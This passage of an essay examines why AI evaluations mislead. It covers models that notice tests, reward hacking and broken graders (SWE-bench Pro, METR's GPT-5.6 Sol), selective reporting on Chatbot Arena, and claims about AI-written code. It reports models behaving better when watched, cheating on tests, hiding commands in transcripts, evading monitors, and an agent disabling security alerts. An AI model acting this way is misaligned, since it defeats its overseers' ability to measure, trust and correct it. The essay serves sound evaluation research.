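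OpenAI has published a more direct comparison of tests with ordinary use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymized records from Codex, the company's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

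Unlike the Volkswagens, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The researchers think this depended on what the models believed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This is plausible, since a model that suspects an attacker planted the warning has a reason to ignore it. But the models made these guesses themselves, so the wrong guesses may have been more common in the harder cases.

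OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test results also tended to do better in ordinary use, so the test still helped to compare them. It was much less useful for predicting how often a particular model would fail. Judging by the gaps between the six models' test and real results, a model that respected warnings in 50% of test cases might do so in anywhere from about 60% to 87% of real ones. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only roughly, so differences in difficulty may explain some of each gap.

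### Experiments that change the awareness itself

Tests can differ from ordinary use in several ways, so comparing a model's behavior in the two doesn't isolate the effect of the model thinking it is being tested. A cleaner experiment keeps the task the same and changes only whether the model thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of test conversations. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suggested the innocent explanation that recognizing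 a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. Even if that is right, the model's test scores would be somewhat better than its behavior in ordinary use.

The same kind of experiment on Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. But *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's point that suspicion may be part of how the model recognizes people who want to misuse it. If so, suppressing suspicion removes a defense that would also work outside a test, and the experiment exaggerates the problem.

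Researchers can also change what the model reads. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence may also act partly as a reminder to behave, which would have some effect even on a model that already suspected a test.

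Other researchers have found smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and saw little change in the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. These results do not rule out larger effects in newer models, but they do mean that nobody should assume a score is worthless just because the model detected the test.

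### A switch that nobody designed

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized the emissions test, and the company installed it so that its diesel cars would pass. An AI model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone deciding that it should.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI also published, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that a model reasoned more about how its tasks would be graded or supervised as the company trained it to be more capable. This reasoning arose without special training on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Heidari and colleagues found that their probes could separate tests from ordinary messages even in models that had only learned to predict text, though less well than after further training. This is not very surprising, because the internet contains many exams and articles about AI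 tests.

Developers may still encourage the behavior by accident. If they reward a model for behaving well in artificial scenarios, it may learn to behave well when a scenario looks artificial.

An investigator who suspects a defeat device can search the car's software for the instructions that operate it. An AI model may contain no such instructions, only billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually, and the probes that could reveal a mechanism for behaving differently during tests are not yet reliable. Threatening to punish deliberate cheating makes sense for carmakers but would do little about behavior that AI developers neither intended nor know about. The Volkswagen software also had one fixed purpose, while a model has to infer what a test is for and, as the warnings study suggests, may infer wrongly.

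### Making tests harder to recognize

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real work inside the company. But Anthropic concedes that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe. A developer therefore can't be sure that a test is realistic just because the model has stopped remarking that it's being tested. OpenAI adds that newer models may easily recognize a setting that seemed realistic to the previous generation.

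West Virginia's researchers could test cars on real roads. The closest equivalent for an unreleased AI model is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rates of various kinds of misbehavior in these replies as forecasts, which they compared with the model's behavior after its release. Signs that the model was aware of being tested were about as common in the replayed conversations as in real ones, and much rarer than in traditional tests.

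The replays correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehavior would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half between models. A set of deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7 of the 13, about the same as chance. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They also predicted that one form of reward hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and it occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. When a model uses tools such as a file system, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can also show the tested model that it is in a simulation.

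Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, replaying 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI also uses AI auditors that search for failures by changing the task and trying again. These auditors have found models using other people's passwords and inventing replacement records without telling the user. They can find a failure that would take months to appear in ordinary conversations, but they don't show how often it would happen, and a model may also recognize their scenarios as tests.

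### Watching ordinary use

Monitoring a model after release avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it may find a failure only after it has harmed someone. OpenAI disclosed a case from its own offices in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehavior and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. Comparing two models is also difficult when different people use them for different tasks. A model that recognizes tests may also recognize monitoring, and Anthropic warns that models may understand how they are supervised better than researchers think.

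A developer could instead accept that models will notice tests and train them to behave the same way regardless. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for Claude. The model can still say it suspects a test, so the developer doesn't have to discourage remarks that reveal its awareness. Checking for invariance requires a comparison like peralice's. Invariance can't be the only goal, though. Fable 5.1 was the more consistent of the two Fable models, but it took the forbidden shortcut more than half the time, whether or not it had been told about the benchmark.

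## Satisfying the checker instead of the task: sales quotas and AI graders

Volkswagen's software cheated only while regulators were testing a car, but the American bank Wells Fargo counted its employees' sales every day. For more than a decade, thousands of employees made sales that would count, whether or not the customer wanted the product. AI systems can similarly satisfy a program that grades their work without doing the task. The program can also fail work that is correct.

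### What counted as a sale

Wells Fargo said it wanted "full and long-lasting" relationships with its customers, based on what they needed. As a proxy, it used the cross-sell metric, the average number of accounts and other products per household. The bank published this number from at least 2000 until 2016 and told investors that the steady rise proved its strategy was working.

To keep it rising, managers gave every branch sales goals and ranked employees by how well they met them. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But employees caught cheating mostly blamed pressure from their managers and seldom mentioned the bonuses, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm.

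The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true in a 2020 settlement, describes what these employees did. They could get credit for a new account only if it had money in it, so some opened one without asking the customer and moved the customer's own money into it. The bank's investigators called this simulated funding. Employees also made up PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had ordered. They gamed the quotas without forgery too, by persuading customers to open second checking accounts they would never use. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts.

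The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) found that Wells Fargo employees opened hundreds of thousands of deposit accounts and submitted tens of thousands of credit card applications without customers' authorization. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied this finding. The often-cited figure of two million fake accounts comes from adding the order's counts of the 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers "may not have" authorized between May 2011 and July 2015. In 2020, Wells Fargo admitted opening millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products from 2002 to 2016.

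The suspect accounts earned the bank little money. Only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts produced any fees, and the bank had to refund those fees, which totaled about $2 million.

### A record year without real growth

In 2013 the cross-sell metric rose by 0.11 products per household, and Wells Fargo told investors that the metric had reached a record. Of this increase, 0.04 came from starting to count accounts for sending money abroad, a change the bank did not disclose. The other 0.07 came from products that customers had not used for at least a year. An unused debit card could stay in the count for up to four years.

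Wells Fargo later calculated a version of the metric that excluded unused products, and found that as many as 10% of the products in the published figure had not been used in the previous 12 months. It never released this version, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices. The bank's $500 million payment for misleading investors was part of a $3 billion settlement, according to *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020), an announcement by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator.

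Unwanted accounts also made the next year's goals harder to meet, because managers set those goals by adding growth to the previous year's sales. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, including 200 that customers don't want, and its next goal is 1,050. If customers still want only 800, the branch needs 250 unwanted sales to meet the goal, which is 25% more than before for a 5% higher goal.

Wells Fargo did have a second measure that showed the problem. It tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts into which somebody put more than a trivial amount of money. This funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank reduced its goals and tightened its controls. Simulated funding inflated the rate, but the decline was still visible.

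Managers then began to treat the funding rate as a target too. The head of Arizona's branches told a district manager to keep stores above the required 87.5% but warned against the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100%. Some employees said they had simulated funding because of such quality thresholds. Customer surveys could also be gamed, since an employee who expected a bad review could replace the customer's phone number with a false one. In one branch, at least 192 numbers were deleted this way.

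Senior executives also misread the number of dismissals. When they learned in 2013 that the bank had fired 1% of the division's staff for sales violations, they took it as proof that the other 99% were honest. But the 1% included only those who had been caught, and firing a different 1% every year eventually adds up to a much larger share of the staff.

### How a program grades an AI system's work

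Wells Fargo's system could record that an account had money in it, but not whether the customer had asked for the account. In AI evaluation, a grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an AI system's answer is correct, and it also has to rely on what it can check. For a math problem, a program may compare the final number with a stored answer. For code, it usually runs the code on test cases. For an essay or a legal memo, developers often have another AI model score the work against written instructions.

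Suppose a model must write a program that sorts customers' names alphabetically, ignoring capitalization. The grader runs the program on three lists of names and compares the results with the correct order. If all three lists are in lower case, the grader will accept a program that mishandles capitals. If the test also requires the program to be called `sort_clients`, which the instructions never mention, the grader will reject a correct program with any other name.

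These errors can cancel out in a model's total score and still distort a comparison between models. For example, two models might each attempt 100 tasks. The grader rejects 10% of correct answers from both. It accepts 20% of model A's wrong answers and 50% of model B's, because B has become good at producing wrong answers that pass.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 70 | 60 |
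| Correct answers that pass | 63 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 6 | 20 |
| Reported score | 69 | 74 |

A developer who checked the grader on model A would find the score almost exactly right, but the same grader ranks the worse model first. Its error rate depends on which model it is grading, so developers have to measure it again for each new model.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark that takes its tasks from real software projects and grades solutions with hidden tests. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation.

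An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. The tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%.

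As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests required details that the instructions did not mention. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, and some instructions directed the model toward the wrong behavior.

The 30% estimate comes from OpenAI, whose models compete on this benchmark, so a similar result from an outsider would be stronger evidence. The estimate may be too low because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The engineers could also read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, so the estimate could be too high if that analysis influenced them.

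A score well above 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a model cheated, although Hyrax (2026), in an article for software companies, describes about 70% as a "noise ceiling". A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these tasks presumably had tests that were too easy. In others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement, reproduced the fix from its training data or looked it up.

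Looking up the fix seems to have been common. Hyrax reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, used an AI agent to review how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's stored history or from the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions this way.

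When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved, so it could evidently solve most of them without copying. Preventing copying may not account for the whole 14-point drop, since restricting internet access also takes away manuals that a programmer would normally consult.

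### Reward hacking

A programmer who finds a ready-made fix at work saves the company money, but a model that does the same in a test of whether it can write the fix itself defeats the purpose of the test. Whether finding the fix counts as reward hacking (exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task) therefore depends on what the task was meant to be and how clear the instructions were about that.

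Training can produce this behavior without anyone wanting it. Many recent models improve through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. Suppose the model passes one attempt in a hundred by finding the answer key. The grader gives that attempt full marks, so the model becomes slightly more likely to look for answer keys next time. A Wells Fargo trainee who saw that the top sellers opened accounts for their relatives would have learned a similar lesson.

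Models differ widely in how often they do this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating, 11%, and Grok had the highest, 78%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in a different test of 25 scenarios, run by the security company Gray Swan, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok in both tests, but the testers selected the scenarios, so neither of its rates predicts how often it would cheat in an actual office.

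Models may also study the grader itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

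### One model, three time horizons

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

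| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The confidence intervals account for chance variation in the results under one rule, but not for the choice of rule, so the interval of 5 to 40 hours ends far below 270 hours.

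An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. A model attempts tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 hours. It cheats in 10% of attempts at the 4-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at the 16-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 70% |

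If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls by 20 points each time the tasks get four times longer, and it reaches 50% on 16-hour tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate falls by only 10 points each time and is still 70% on 16-hour tasks. The tester then has to extend the line through two more fourfold increases, to 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 hours, to estimate where it would reach 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts and fitting a straight line to the rest gives an estimate of about 60 hours.

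The average success rate is 70% under one rule and 80% under the other, which looks like a modest difference. The horizon increases sixteenfold because the line has become flatter, so a small change in its height moves the crossing point a long way. The highest figure also depends on the line continuing far beyond the longest task tested. METR's real calculation is more elaborate but has the same weakness, and METR considers 270 hours far outside the range where its tasks give reliable results.

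The best rule for scoring attempts that cheat depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should count cheating as failure, because an answer copied from a test file is useless in a job that has no test file. But this rule may underestimate what the model is capable of, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

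METR published all three figures, which at least lets readers see how much the horizon depends on the rule. METR also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory using slightly different instructions might get a different horizon under the same rule. METR judged the model's actual ability from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

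In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its test, which should reduce the need to extrapolate but would not stop a model from cheating on them. The title of the update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Reading transcripts and grading twice

A transcript, the record of what a model wrote and which commands it ran, often shows how the model got its score, which the score alone does not. It can show that the right answer came from a file the model should not have opened, as in Cursor's review.

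Reading a random sample of a model's successful attempts takes little effort and catches common forms of cheating. If 5% of the successes involve cheating, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only 1% do, the sample will miss them all about 60% of the time. When estimating a time horizon, it makes sense to read every transcript from the longest tasks, because a few false passes there can change the result more than dozens on short tasks.

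These calculations assume that the reader recognizes cheating when it appears in a transcript. In the Hugging Face incident, METR had so much to read that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, because in roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, the agents that produced them had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

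Adding another grader with different weaknesses can catch some of what the original grader misses. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro, one by engineers and one by AI agents, give a rough idea of how much. The engineers found 249 broken tasks and the agents 200, so if the engineers were right, the agents missed at least 49, or about 20%. Where the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgment overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. This weakness in the AI reviewers is worrying because such tests let wrong work pass.

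People may have to grade open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI grader may therefore be least dependable on the work that is hardest to check automatically. But human grading is slow, and experts can disagree about an argument even with plenty of time.

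Testers can also close the shortcut and run the test again, as Cursor did, or tell the model not to take it. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. This is worth trying, but a better score afterwards might only mean that the model has found a shortcut the testers don't know about.

If developers build any of these checks into the reward, it can fail the way Wells Fargo's funding rate did. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor finds cheating in its written reasoning may keep cheating but stop writing about it, just as models can learn to stop mentioning tests they still notice. Mazeika warns that developers may already be accidentally training models to evade monitors.

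METR therefore thought it was a good sign that OpenAI had avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, even though the model's cheating prevented METR from reliably measuring its time horizon. METR said it might become more concerned if a future model showed much less cheating, because that model might have learned to hide it.

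## Choosing which figures to publish: company earnings and AI progress claims

METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. Another organization might have published only the most impressive one, which would still have come from a real calculation. Investors have long faced this problem, because a company can often present several accurate versions of its profit. AI developers can similarly choose which test scores to publish, and which statistics about how much of their own work AI now does.

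### Profit without the unusual costs

American companies calculate their official profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish adjusted earnings, which leave out costs that managers consider unusual, such as a legal settlement or the closing of a factory. A retailer might close some of its shops every year and always leave out the cost.

| Year | Adjusted earnings ($ million) | Cost of closing shops ($ million) | Official profit ($ million) |
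|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 110 | 42 | 68 |
| 3 | 121 | 55 | 66 |

Suppose a company leaves the cost of closing shops out of its adjusted earnings every year. Its adjusted earnings grow by 10% a year while its official profit shrinks. Every number is correct, but closing shops has become a normal cost of running the company, and an investor who reads only the adjusted figure will miss it.

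Leaving out a cost can also make the figure more useful. If a flood ruins a warehouse, the profit without the flood is probably a better guide to next year. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 chief financial officers, who thought good earnings were above all sustainable and repeatable. They also looked for consistent reporting choices and no one-time items. By that standard, the retailer could leave out the flood, but not closures that happen every year. American companies that publish adjusted earnings must show how they calculated them from the official figure, so investors can check whether the "unusual" costs recur.

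### Giving up value to reach a target

A company can also change what it does in order to report the profit it wants. In a survey of more than 400 executives, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) found that 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings, which means keeping profit steady from year to year. An earlier version, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004), reports this as the share who "would give up" value, so some executives may have been describing what they were willing to do rather than what they had done. Most companies saw earnings as the number outsiders cared about most, even more than cash flow, and expected investors to react severely to a missed target.

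The executives would rather make such real sacrifices than use the discretion that accounting rules allow. For example, a manager who is $2 million short of a forecast can postpone $2 million of maintenance. Profit this quarter really is $2 million higher, so an auditor will find nothing wrong. If a machine then breaks down and costs $5 million to replace, the company has lost $3 million by meeting its forecast. The English hospital that delayed eye patients' follow-up appointments similarly met its target with accurate figures that did not cover the harm.

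In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) argued that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time. They relied mainly on what executives told them, which is better evidence that a practice is common than of how much it costs. The comparison is still plausible, because small losses at most companies can add up to more than huge losses at a few.

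### Twenty-seven versions of one model

A developer close to releasing an AI model usually has several candidates that differ in their last stages of training. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, some of that score is likely to be luck.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical method turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their contests.

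The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta on the main ranking between January and March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10. Meta's total rose to 43 when the researchers included a separate ranking for models that handle images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they withdrew. The researchers could not see those scores, so they could not work out how much Meta had gained.

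A simple calculation gives an idea of what luck alone could add. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each score contains an independent random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the 27 scores will be about right. But the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be too high by about

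2.0 × 10 = 20 points

| Equally good versions tested | Expected luck in the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Singh and colleagues suggested that the website limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. That would still leave 8.5 points of luck, because most of the gain comes from the first few versions. They also wanted the website to publish every score permanently, which would let readers see all 27 results and discount the best one themselves.

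An error of 10 points is realistic. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10. Four other models ranked between the two identical ones, so a chance gain of 17 points can move a model several places up the ranking, even though it makes little difference to how often the model wins.

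In practice, the versions differ in quality. Suppose their true quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 27 should score about 28 points above average. Half of that lead reflects true quality and half is luck, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Testing more versions does give the developer a better model, but the published score still overstates the model's quality by about 14 points.

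### How large is the advantage?

The website's operator, now called Arena, replied that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. "Best" here means the model that Arena's visitors prefer. The reply is a fair defense of private testing but a weaker defense of publishing only the highest score.

Arena also said that the paper greatly exaggerated the effect. In a summary, Singh and colleagues gave a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but their main text gave about 50 points from 20 versions. These figures cannot both be right. Arena objected that they came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

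Much of this disagreement is about the size of the random error. The highest score among 50 equally good versions will be, on average, 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies an error of about 5 points, half the error in the example above. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's later policy, the error would be about 1.7 times as large, and the gain would be about 19 points. An estimate of 100 points from luck therefore seems far too high, but 11 is probably too low for a model with few votes.

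Arena's best argument is that a lucky score's advantage shrinks after release, as new visitors cast votes that played no part in the developer's choice of version. If half of a model's votes come from after its release, a 20-point advantage from luck shrinks to about 10. By September 2025, LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, had adopted a policy under which a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes. This should help someone who looks at the ranking a month later, but news reports on release day may still repeat the lucky score.

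The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test. It said it had helped test nine versions from Cohere, an AI company that employs several of the paper's authors. Both accounts may be true, since a policy open to everyone still mostly benefits developers with many versions to test.

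Private testing also gives developers visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to real visitors. The experiment is still a reason to suspect that high Arena scores partly reflect preparation for Arena's style of question.

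A developer can select results in the same way without submitting anything to a public ranking. It might run a model on 20 benchmarks and announce the best six results, or try several harnesses (the software around a model during a test) and announce only the highest score.

### How much of the code AI writes

AI developers also publish figures about their own work. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), announced in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generated about 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. The share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

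The share of code written by AI can rise without any increase in output. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If AI now writes 80 of those lines, its share is 80%, and the company gets the same amount of code as before. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but the company gets five times as much code. The percentage also doesn't show whether anybody needed the code.

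Anthropic also published a figure for total output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The article's introduction instead uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, which cannot give exactly the same ratio because output had already begun to rise in 2025.

The company acknowledged that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also said that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes an obvious reason to pad their code. Meta, by contrast, was aiming for a share of AI-generated code similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Such a target could encourage engineers to use AI even when they would be faster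 without it.

The shares are good evidence that engineers now use AI for most of their coding. They also direct or review this code, so they presumably find much of it usable. Anthropic gave one example that is closer to an outcome. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Google reported that it finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Both examples may be accurate, but the companies chose them, so readers can't tell how typical they are.

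### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records of when these developers used AI tools to compare changes in adopters' work with changes among similar developers.

| What the economists counted | Increase after adopting autonomous coding agents |
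|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Older tools had smaller effects on commits. Tools that only complete a line or function raised them by 40%, and interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and report that the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise.

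They explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare the release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, the standard formula with this elasticity is

output = ((AI⁻³ + human⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If AI effort and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited AI effort could not raise it above 1.26. This example assumes equal weights, but it shows how coding can increase a lot while finished software increases only a little.

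The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a company automates more of its review, releases might catch up with commits, so the gap the economists found may not be permanent.

Other evidence points to a similar gap for earlier tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. In the study's published data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), they estimated that this use of AI had raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. They measured output by counting code contributions, so the 3.6% is also a measure of activity.

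These studies may miss some of AI's value. A company can write useful software for its own staff without releasing it, and people have only so much time to spend on apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one. The studies may also overstate AI's effect on commits if developers adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The results come from GitHub, and AI companies may have found better ways to turn code into products. But a claim that an eightfold increase in code has produced close to eight times as much useful software needs evidence from after the code is written.

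### Developers who felt faster

People who use AI can misjudge whether it saves them time. In 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers chose their tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, but Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, notes that the programmers thought AI had made them faster.

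That result is for the AI tools of early 2025, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates from the second experiment.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
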